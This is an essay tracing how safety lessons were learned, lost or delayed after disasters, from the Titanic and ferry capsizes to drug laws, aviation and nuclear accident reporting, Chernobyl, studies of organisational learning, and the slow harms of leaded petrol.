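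Many seats in the lifeboats the officers launched were empty. The first boat left with about 28 people, and another left with 12. Passengers saw little reason to leave a warm, well-lit ship for an open rowing boat eight storeys below. Tim Maltin's *If Titanic had had more lifeboats, everybody could have been saved* (2019) puts the number of unused places in the 18 boats at 423. The officers could have saved hundreds more people with the same boats if they had been able to persuade them to leave.

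Extra boats could have been useful even if nobody had time to launch them. The water was so cold that it killed nearly everyone who stayed in it, but about 40 people survived on the last two collapsible boats, which floated off the deck as the ship went down. More boats would probably have saved some lives, but they would not have saved everyone.

### Two inquiries and a treaty

The US Senate held its own inquiry and called for new laws on safety at sea. Congress soon passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required radio operators to hold a federal licence and ships to listen constantly for distress signals (Library of Congress, 2024). The British inquiry made 24 recommendations in July 1912 (*Recommendations*). The main changes from this period fall into four groups.

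| Stage of the accident | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The ship steamed fast at night towards reported ice | Advice to slow down or change course; an ice patrol |
| Flooding | Water filled five compartments and spilled into the rest | A committee to study double hulls, watertight decks and closer bulkheads |
| Call for help | The nearest radio operator was asleep | Continuous radio watch |
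| Evacuation | There were too few seats, and many were empty | Boats for everyone, weekly drills and trained boat crews |

The responses to the collision and the flooding addressed causes of the sinking, while radio watches and lifeboats reduce deaths once a ship is in trouble. The most concrete measure against the causes was the International Ice Patrol, which the United States runs to find icebergs near the shipping lanes and broadcast their positions. The British recommendation on speed relied on instructions in each company's regulations, and the one on flooding left the details to a committee.

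Mersey had received advice that closer subdivision would probably have kept the Titanic afloat longer, but he noted in *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* that the Board had no real power to supervise this part of a ship's design. More time might have saved more people than more lifeboats would have. The liner Carpathia arrived at about four in the morning, so another two or three hours afloat would have given the old plan of ferrying passengers to a rescue ship a chance to work.

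Mersey also wanted to abolish the rule that let ships with good watertight compartments carry fewer lifeboats. Under his proposal, owners could no longer use one safeguard as a reason to leave out another.

In January 1914, delegates in London signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. It required passenger ships to carry lifeboats for everyone aboard and to hold drills, and Britain passed its own law to support it, as HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea* explains. The First World War began that year, and the convention never came into force as a treaty, although some countries adopted parts of it. Governments agreed on a second version in 1929, which took effect in 1933, 21 years after the Titanic sank.

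Governments replaced the Safety of Life at Sea convention with new versions in 1948, 1960 and 1974. Maitland's *Lessons of the Titanic 1912-2012, Part 4* reports that the 1948 version required governments to investigate accidents to ships flying their flags, and that later versions kept this duty. Since 1959 governments have worked on such rules through a permanent body, now called the International Maritime Organization (Sanger, *From Disaster to Framework*).

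The 1974 version also made the rules easier to update. Previously, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had accepted it, which could take years. Most technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. This helps keep rules from going out of date, as Britain's lifeboat table did when it went unchanged for 18 years, but someone still has to propose the amendment.

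### Ships that sank with enough boats

The first severe test of the new lifeboat rules came in May 1914, when the British liner Empress of Ireland collided with a coal ship in fog on the St Lawrence River. The liner had enough boats for everyone but sank in about 14 minutes, and the crew could launch only a few. Carter and colleagues count 1,012 deaths, including more passengers than died on the Titanic.

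In July 1915 the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over beside its dock in Chicago with about 2,500 people aboard, and 844 died. Its owners had added lifeboats and rafts earlier that month in response to the new concern about safety. George Hilton, a transport historian who wrote a book about the disaster, argued that this extra weight high on the ship tipped it over. Others put more blame on the ship's poor design, the crowd aboard and the crew's handling of the ballast. The Eastland had nearly capsized before its owners added the boats, so the added weight may have triggered the disaster without being its main cause.

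The British inquiry had discussed this danger three years earlier. A lawyer asked Chalmers whether more boats might make a ship "tender", meaning slow to right itself when it leans. Chalmers replied that they would not on a big ship, and that ballast could easily correct the problem if they did. That answer was reasonable for the Titanic, but the Eastland was less than a twentieth of its size and had a troublesome ballast system.

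The Britannic, a younger sister of the Titanic, is a more encouraging case. After 1912 its builders gave it higher bulkheads and better davits, as Sanger notes. In November 1916, while serving as a hospital ship, it hit a mine in the Aegean and sank in about 55 minutes, a third of the time the Titanic took. Open portholes helped water spread past the improved bulkheads. But only 30 of the more than 1,000 people aboard died, most of them in boats that left without orders and drifted into the turning propellers. The boats helped save the rest, as did daylight, warmer water and nearby rescue ships.

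Lifeboat rules did not address the cause of later ferry disasters, which was water on the vehicle deck. A car ferry's vehicle deck is long and open, usually without cross walls, so that cars can drive on at one end and off at the other. Water that gets onto this deck runs to the lower side whenever the ship leans. Its weight makes the ship lean further, more water runs down, and the ferry can capsize within minutes. This happened to the British ferry Princess Victoria in 1953, when a storm flooded its vehicle deck and 133 people died.

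In March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. Captains had asked the company for lights on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but managers rejected the idea. New rules then required such lights, and required new ferries to be more stable.

In September 1994 waves broke the locks on the bow visor of the Estonia, a ferry crossing the Baltic, and its vehicle deck flooded. The ship soon leaned too far for the crew to lower its lifeboats, and 852 of the 989 people aboard died. In 1996 several northern European countries agreed that ferries must stay upright with up to half a metre of water on the vehicle deck. The rule directly addressed the cause of the disaster, 43 years after the Princess Victoria sank, but the problem of launching lifeboats from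 a leaning ship remained. When the South Korean ferry Sewol capsized in 2014, its crew had reportedly launched only two boats, according to The Conversation's *Another Titanic change is needed to save more lives at sea* (2014).

### Counting the losses

Carter and colleagues searched accident reports, newspapers and shipping registers for every fatal accident to a seagoing British passenger ship since 1900, leaving out the world wars. They found no such accidents between 2000 and their study in 2019. The last two columns below come from dividing their totals. Some of those totals are minimums because the records are incomplete.

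| Period | Fatal accidents | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per fatal accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1914 | 51 | 4,990 | 333 | 98 |
| 1919–1939 | 26 | 577 | 27 | 22 |
| 1946–1969 | 9 | 566 | 24 | 63 |
| 1970–1999 | 4 | 200 | 7 | 50 |

Deaths per year fell by 98 percent over the century. The Titanic and the Empress of Ireland account for half of the deaths before the First World War. Even without those two ships, about 164 people a year died in that period, six times the rate between the wars.

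More lifeboats and better drills should reduce the number of deaths in each accident. But without the same two ships, the average was about 50 deaths per fatal accident both before 1914 and in 1970–1999. The later average covers only four accidents, and 193 of the 200 deaths were on the Herald. The records also leave out accidents that everyone survived, so a perfect evacuation would remove an accident from the table without reducing the average. The figures therefore can't show that lifeboats made little difference. But fatal accidents became about 25 times rarer, and better evacuation alone is unlikely to explain that.

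Radar probably explains part of the improvement. Ships began to use it widely after the Second World War, and it helps them avoid other ships and the shore in fog. Fatal collisions and strandings fell from 12 in 1919–1939 to one in 1946–1969. Fires and explosions, which radar doesn't prevent, fell only from nine to six. A smaller fleet should have reduced both kinds of accident, so the difference is evidence that radar and the radio beacons introduced with it helped, though the numbers are small.

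Fatal strandings had already fallen from 20 before the First World War to five between the wars, when most ships had no radar, so radar cannot explain that improvement. Ships had better radios by then, and the oldest vessels had left service. National safety rules were also stricter, but the international convention did not take effect until 1933. These changes overlapped, and the casualty figures don't separate their effects.

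The figures also don't account for the number of voyages or passengers. Britain's passenger fleet shrank as travellers moved to aircraft, so some of the decline happened because fewer people were at sea.

Other countries' fleets continued to suffer disasters on the scale of the Titanic. In December 1987, nine months after the Herald capsized, the overcrowded Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with an oil tanker and caught fire. More than 4,000 people probably died, the most in any peacetime shipwreck. The ferry was sailing between two Philippine ports, and SOLAS applies mainly to international voyages.

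## How lessons are drawn, kept and lost

The safety treaty that followed the Titanic took 21 years to come into force. After some other disasters, legislators changed the law within months. In other cases, investigators worked out what had gone wrong, but people running the same kind of machine never received the findings. The histories of medicines, aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars include examples of both, as well as a rule that a government dropped and then had to bring back.

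### Two drug disasters and two laws

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that could cure serious bacterial infections. Patients took it as tablets or powder until 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee heard from its salesmen that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. He checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance, but nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law didn't require anyone to. Massengill shipped 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide that September. People drank about six gallons, and more than 100 died, many of them children.

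Doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm about five weeks after the first shipments. Their patients had died of kidney failure within days of taking the same new product, so the cause was easy to trace. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly its whole field staff to track down the remaining bottles. It could seize them only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol and it had none. If Massengill had called the product a solution, the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

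A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Congress passed it in June 1938, with a new requirement that manufacturers show the FDA that a drug was safe before they sold it. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the manufacturer could sell the drug.

Thalidomide was the next test of that law. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced the sedative in 1957, and doctors in more than 40 countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 babies had severe physical abnormalities as a result. The harm appeared months after the mother had taken the drug, and doctors in West Germany and Australia made the connection only four years after the drug's introduction.

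In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer who had worked on the animal tests of Elixir Sulfanilamide as a graduate student. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. At first she was worried about reports of nerve damage in adults and knew nothing of any danger to unborn children. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. It had already given tablets to about 20,000 Americans in loosely supervised trials, but only 17 affected babies were known in the United States.

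Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. The 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, with the help of a stubborn reviewer, Frances Kelsey, so Eguiluz and colleagues give the amendments too much credit when they write that requiring rigorous trials ensured such a disaster would not happen again. The best-known part of the 1962 law, the requirement to prove that a drug works, also had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until newspapers reported Kelsey's story. Other parts of the law did address weaknesses that the case had exposed. Approval after 60 days was no longer automatic, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent before giving them experimental drugs.

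Requiring proof that drugs work turned out to be worthwhile. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement did more harm than good, because the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been of little use.

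In both 1938 and 1962, legislators already had a bill when the disaster happened. This let them respond quickly, but it also meant that the 1962 law was partly designed to address a different problem.

### Investigation without blame

Aviation depends less on scandals to get its lessons adopted because it has permanent institutions for studying accidents. The most important is the system of international rules that grew out of the 1944 Chicago Convention, which led to the founding of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, explained in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that a safety investigation under ICAO's framework is meant to find out what happened and prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability.

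Courts can still decide who was at fault, but they do so separately from the accident investigation. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. The board can't make rules, so it sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to reply but can refuse. This division leaves investigators free to criticise the regulator, but the regulator doesn't always follow their advice.

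Keeping blame out of the investigation matters because the people who made a mistake hold most of the evidence about it, and they may keep quiet if they expect punishment. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of the failures in their organisations deserved blame. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes her finding that they usually said 2 to 5 percent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy, so many failures go unreported.

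People can also learn what went wrong from a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but nobody told TWA.

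In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread this kind of warning. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes how it lets pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence. NASA runs the system, so pilots don't have to report themselves to their regulator, and removes names before publishing reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

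An airline may ignore a warning. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, write that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made the changes.

Flying has nonetheless become far safer. Eguiluz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per departure in the United States or Canada in 1959, and the recent odds of a fatal accident in the United States or European Union at 1 in 29 million. They credit regulation for the improvement. But engines became more reliable over the same decades, and airlines acquired better radar and flight simulators, so we can't tell from these figures how much regulation contributed. Jet airliners were also still new in 1959, which makes the starting point look unusually bad.

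Accident rates have continued to fall since then. The head of the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, said in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* that there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

Single years are harder to interpret. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* counts four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten the year before, while IATA (2026) counts eight, up from seven. The two organisations include different flights and accidents, which can reverse the trend when the numbers are this small. Both report that more people died in 2025. On ICAO's count, as the Flight Safety Foundation reports, deaths rose from 296 to 387, and 260 of the 387 came from one Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June.

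Each investigation is also more valuable when accidents are rare. If a year has only a handful of fatal crashes, one late report can delay much of what the industry might learn from them. IATA has complained about this, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### Three Mile Island and peer review

The American nuclear industry's equivalent of the TWA crash was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to a reactor's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as it should have, but the valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A control-room light went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators believed it had closed. Other readings led them to think there was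 too much water in the system, and they cut back the emergency supply. About half the reactor core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They were lucky that the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and that they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, warned colleagues that a repeat at full power could damage the core. The company had still not passed his warning to the plants when the Three Mile Island accident happened more than a year later.

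Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego, explained their motive in a Los Angeles Times essay that proposes a similar body for AI companies. One badly run plant could destroy public confidence in all of them, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs.

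INPO collects reports of equipment failures and operating errors and sends the important ones to every plant. Nobody had done this after Davis-Besse. It also runs peer reviews. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant, watching the operators work, interviewing them and comparing what it finds with the best practice elsewhere. The plant's managers receive a confidential report and a grade. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

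Companies respond more strongly to the threat of closure than to the threat of embarrassment. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. The board may have learned what was wrong with its managers from peer review, but it did not take the problem seriously until the government ordered the shutdown.

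Between 1980 and the late 1990s, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one, and plants' output rose from less than 60 percent of the maximum possible to more than 80 percent. Victor credits INPO with making plants both safer and more profitable, but he sits on its advisory board, and in his essay he doesn't compare them with plants outside the system. The United States had no such plants, because every company with a nuclear plant joined. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

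Its reviewers also missed a leak at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002 workers there discovered that boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, through several rounds of inspection.

Some critics doubt that any such system can be enough. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued after Three Mile Island that some accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable. A nuclear plant has so many interacting parts that nobody can foresee every combination of small faults, and the parts are so closely linked that one failure leads to the next before anyone understands what is happening. Extra safety devices may make this worse, since each is another thing that can fail, as the relief valve did.

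Other researchers replied that some very complex organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, operate for years with hardly any serious accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan note that Perrow later suggested airlines had relatively few serious accidents partly because they spread information about errors efficiently. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because INPO could have made accidents rarer even if, as Perrow's argument implies, some will always happen.

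### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The Soviet Union had a warning about its RBMK reactors four years before Three Mile Island. These reactors used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to cool the fuel. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. This feedback was most dangerous at low power.

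In November 1975, operators at the Leningrad plant were raising power after a shutdown, with most of the control rods withdrawn, when part of the core overheated. A fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped. A commission investigated, and specialists learned a good deal about how unstable the reactor could become in this state. They proposed changes to the fuel, control rods and emergency shutdown system, but few of these had reached the other plants by 1986.

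The authorities kept the Leningrad accident secret. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that also built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the ministry of energy, and Chernobyl's operators received no proper account of what had happened.

A second warning came in 1983, during tests at a new RBMK in Lithuania. The control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When a rod entered the core from its highest position, the graphite went in first and briefly increased the reaction at the bottom, so an emergency shutdown could begin by raising the power. The designers told other plants about this effect and promised to deal with it. But they did not change the rods, and the operating instructions at Chernobyl did not explain the danger.

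On 26 April 1986 the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a test at very low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

The operators had broken several rules to keep the test going, and the first international review, which relied on Soviet accounts, put most of the blame on them. In 1992 the same group of experts revised its report, giving far more weight to the reactor's design and to the failure to share lessons learned at Leningrad and in Lithuania. Nobody can say whether a full account of the 1975 accident would have stopped the test, but the operators would at least have learned from it that withdrawing so many rods at low power was dangerous, not just against the rules.

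After 1986 Soviet engineers changed the fuel, added fixed absorbers and redesigned the control rods in their remaining RBMKs. The rods could have been fixed earlier. Nuclear companies also created a worldwide counterpart to INPO in 1989, and it now helps to review nearly every reactor in the world, according to Victor. It did not prevent the meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami more than 15 metres high could reach the site, but had not built defences against it.

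### Measuring whether organisations learn

Historians remember cases like Chernobyl and Elixir Sulfanilamide because they were striking, which makes them a poor sample for judging whether organisations usually learn from failure. Researchers have therefore tried to measure learning across whole industries.

The best-known study is Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), which examined rocket launches, where failures are common and hard to hide. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They used a statistical model to estimate how an organisation's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Past failures lowered that chance, while past successes made little difference. They also estimated that after a year organisations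 retained 89 percent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 percent of what they had learned from successes.

NASA learned little from a near miss in October 2002, when a piece of foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and struck a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated only briefly. In January 2003 foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. NASA then stopped shuttle flights, and a board of inquiry made 29 recommendations. The physical fault was similar both times, and Desai said the response differed because people had counted the first flight as a success (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

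Managers can change this. Madsen and other colleagues later studied two decades of faults on uncrewed NASA missions. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that when NASA's leaders stressed safety and the importance of a project, staff were more likely to recognise near misses as warnings.

Haunschild and Sullivan studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They asked whether airlines learned more when their past accidents had varied causes or similar ones. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the formula −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four different causes in equal shares scores about 1.39. They then compared each airline's score for the previous three years with its accident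 and incident rate, allowing for its size, age, profits and several other factors.

Variety in the causes of past accidents helped airlines avoid later ones. On average, airlines had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. Those whose past accidents were one standard deviation more varied in cause than average had about 1.7 fewer. A similar increase in the number of past accidents, whatever their causes, was associated with a reduction of only about 0.2.

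One executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might matter. A pilot at his airline had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a mechanic forgot to replace covers on two engines, which then lost their oil in flight. If there had been two de-icing accidents, managers might have blamed the pilots and stopped there. Because the mistakes were so different, they looked for a common cause and found that the company's emphasis on punctual departures had led everyone to rush.

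The largest airlines showed no benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry flew more miles, which Haunschild and Sullivan take as evidence that these airlines learned from other airlines and from better technology. But cumulative miles always increase, so any other improvement over those years would produce the same result.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on this line of research by showing that a common statistical method can find learning where there is none. The researchers generated series of 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a fixed 1 percent chance of failure, so no learning was possible. They then estimated the effects of past successes and past failures together, as many earlier studies had done. Nearly every time, past failures appeared to make future failure less likely.

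Dividing a record at its failures shows why. Each stretch is a run of successes that ends in a failure, so among attempts with the same number of past failures, the failure always comes after the most successes. This makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure, and past failures appear to lower it. A second problem with running totals makes these results look more statistically reliable than they are.

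The paper lists the rocket and airline studies as using versions of this method. The criticism applies more directly to Madsen and Desai, who counted all past successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted accidents over three years, which is closer to the method the paper recommends, and their main result concerns how varied the accidents were. Their measure of variety has its own weakness, though, because airlines with more accidents also tended to have more varied ones. The paper didn't rerun either study and doesn't claim to refute them.

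The paper did apply its preferred method to about 111,600 liver transplants in the United States. If hospitals learned quickly from failure, a patient should have been safer when the previous patient at the same hospital had died within a day of surgery. Instead, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was, if anything, higher, by about 0.7 percentage points on a base of just over 1 percent. This is some evidence against learning within a few operations, but it doesn't rule out slower changes. Transplant patients are often gravely ill, and one death rarely leads to anything like the inquiry that follows a plane crash.

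The statistics therefore don't establish how much organisations learn on average. There is better evidence for particular mechanisms when investigators can trace them, as they could with the warning that never left Babcock & Wilcox.

### A speed limit lost and restored

Britain set a national speed limit of 20 miles per hour for cars in 1903. Car owners were wealthy and well organised, and most ignored the limit. By the late 1920s many politicians thought a law nearly everyone broke was worse than none. The Road Traffic Act of 1930 removed the limit for cars from the start of 1931. It also introduced compulsory insurance and stronger penalties for dangerous driving.

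In 1934 more than 7,000 people died on British roads. About 70 percent of them were pedestrians and cyclists, and barely one household in ten owned a car. After a campaign by groups such as the Pedestrians' Association, the government introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas in March 1935. This time the police enforced it, using unmarked cars and timed stretches of road, and courts issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first full year. Deaths fell by more than 10 percent in 1935.

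The official figures are stronger evidence that restoring the limit saved lives than that scrapping it killed people. Deaths fell from about 7,300 in 1930 to 6,700 in 1931, the first year without a limit, and then climbed back to 7,300 by 1934. The economic slump may explain the dip, but removing a limit nobody obeyed may also have made little difference. The fall to 6,500 in 1935 was larger, and deaths stayed near that level until 1938 while the number of vehicles grew. Driving tests also became compulsory in 1935 and pedestrian crossings were spreading, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new limit.

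If Britain lost anything, it did so well before 1931, because the police in much of the country had long since stopped enforcing the limit that Parliament repealed.

### Conditions for a lasting rule

Five conditions recur in the cases where people learned quickly: visible harm, a traceable cause, many similar units, open reporting and someone with the power to enforce a remedy. The Elixir Sulfanilamide case met nearly all of them. The victims fell ill within days, they had all taken the same product, and doctors reported what they saw. But the FDA lacked adequate legal power until Congress granted it.

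Having many similar units is an advantage only when the other conditions hold. Every RBMK reactor had the same kind of control rod, so a test on one revealed a danger in all of them. When the designers failed to act on the result, they left every RBMK dangerous.

In several of the worst cases, the failure to share or act on knowledge was a bigger problem than the lack of it. Someone had already seen the fault before the TWA crash, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the loss of Columbia. The information stayed inside one airline, one manufacturer or one ministry, or reached people who didn't treat it as urgent. Open reporting might have prevented the TWA crash and Three Mile Island at little cost. At NASA, the people in charge already knew about the foam, but they needed a reason to take it seriously before anyone had died.

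Enforcement has to last as long as the hazard does. Diethylene glycol is cheap and sweet, and some suppliers still pass it off as a harmless ingredient or let it contaminate one. In 2022, cough syrups and other children's medicines containing it or a related chemical were linked to more than 300 deaths, mostly of young children, in Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. Chemists had known for 85 years that diethylene glycol was poisonous, and they had a standard test for it.

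## Harms that appear only after decades

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within days, so doctors could trace the deaths to the drug by asking what patients had taken. Leaded gasoline, asbestos and the CFCs in refrigerators caused harm far more slowly. By the time researchers could prove it, people all over the world were using these products and large companies depended on selling them.

Exposure keeps growing in the years before the harm appears. The cause also becomes harder to trace, because a man who falls ill at 60 may have to remember what he breathed at 25, and may have smoked or changed jobs since. An industry also forms that can pay experts to contest the evidence. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), groups asbestos, leaded petrol and refrigerant gases with the pesticide DDT, and writes that critics had little influence because the benefits seemed too large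 and the harms "too easy to contest".

### What a 30-year delay does to the numbers

If use of a new material grows by 7 percent a year and its harm takes 30 years to show, annual use by then will be about 7.6 times its starting level (1.07³⁰).

To calculate the deaths, suppose also that people use 1,000 tonnes in the first year, and that every 1,000 tonnes kills ten people, each 30 years after exposure. The second row of the table shows what happens if the industry disputes the evidence for another 20 years.

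| Years since first use | Annual use | Deaths that year | Deaths so far | Deaths still to come if use stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,600 tonnes | 10 | 10 | about 935 |
| 50 | 29,500 tonnes | 39 | about 450 | about 3,600 |

By the time the first ten people die, more than 900 others have already had a fatal exposure, and regulation comes too late to save them. The 20-year dispute then roughly quadruples the final death toll.

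Growth also makes the material look safer than it is. Dividing the ten deaths in year 30 by that year's 7,600 tonnes gives 1.3 deaths per 1,000 tonnes, but the true figure is ten.

Real latencies vary, so some victims fall ill early, which gives an attentive doctor a chance to notice. But the growth rate is realistic. World asbestos production rose from roughly 30,000 tonnes in 1900 to nearly 5 million in the late 1970s, an average of just under 7 percent a year.

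### Lead in petrol

According to Chemistry World, chemists at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a little tetraethyl lead improved an engine's performance. The additive prevented knock, the mistimed explosion of part of the fuel, which limits the power an engine can safely produce. Alcohol also prevented knock, but engines needed much more of it, and nobody could patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

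Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, workers making a lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died and more than 30 went to hospital. Workers had also died at a General Motors site in Dayton and at a DuPont factory. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 its supplier, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, suspended sales while the US Surgeon General held a conference on the fuel.

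The factory workers had handled the concentrated additive and fallen ill quickly, whereas the public would breathe small amounts of lead from exhausts for a lifetime. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the danger to the public was greater. He described the control dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book, predicting that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

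Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the industry, replied that nobody should give up such a useful product on the basis of opinions. He said the company would stop selling it if someone could show that it actually harmed people. This reasonable-sounding position meant that sales would continue until the evidence arrived, however long that took.

A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers in Ohio. None of them could have used leaded petrol for more than about three years. The committee found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer use might cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged the government to keep studying the question. Sales resumed that year, but the government did not continue the research.

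In response to the deaths of 1924, manufacturers enclosed the process and improved the ventilation, which made the factories safer. They learned from the failure, but fixed only the harm they could see. The factories' better safety record was not evidence of whether exhaust fumes were safe.

For the next four decades Kehoe ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that did much of the American research on lead and health, with money from companies that made and sold the additive. He argued that lead occurs naturally in everyone, that the body gets rid of it about as fast as it takes it in, and that it does no harm below a fairly high threshold. For a comparison group with no contact with industry, he tested villagers in rural Mexico and found lead in their bodies too. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they had also been exposed. Once a pollutant has spread everywhere,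 researchers may have no unexposed group left for comparison.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, used the past as a baseline for judging modern lead levels. In the 1950s he worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites, and had to build an unusually clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. He then found more lead at the surface of the ocean than in the deep water, a sign that most of it had arrived recently. In 1965 he argued that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. Patterson and two colleagues later melted old snow and ice from Greenland and found that lead had increased about 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940.

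These measurements disproved the claim that modern lead exposure was natural, but they did not show that it made anyone ill, so Kehoe could still demand proof of harm. Patterson lost research funding from the oil industry, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

Lead began to disappear from American petrol largely because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted from the 1975 model year to control other pollutants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. It also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in leaded petrol on health grounds, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. It held that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, which was the opposite of Kehoe's rule.

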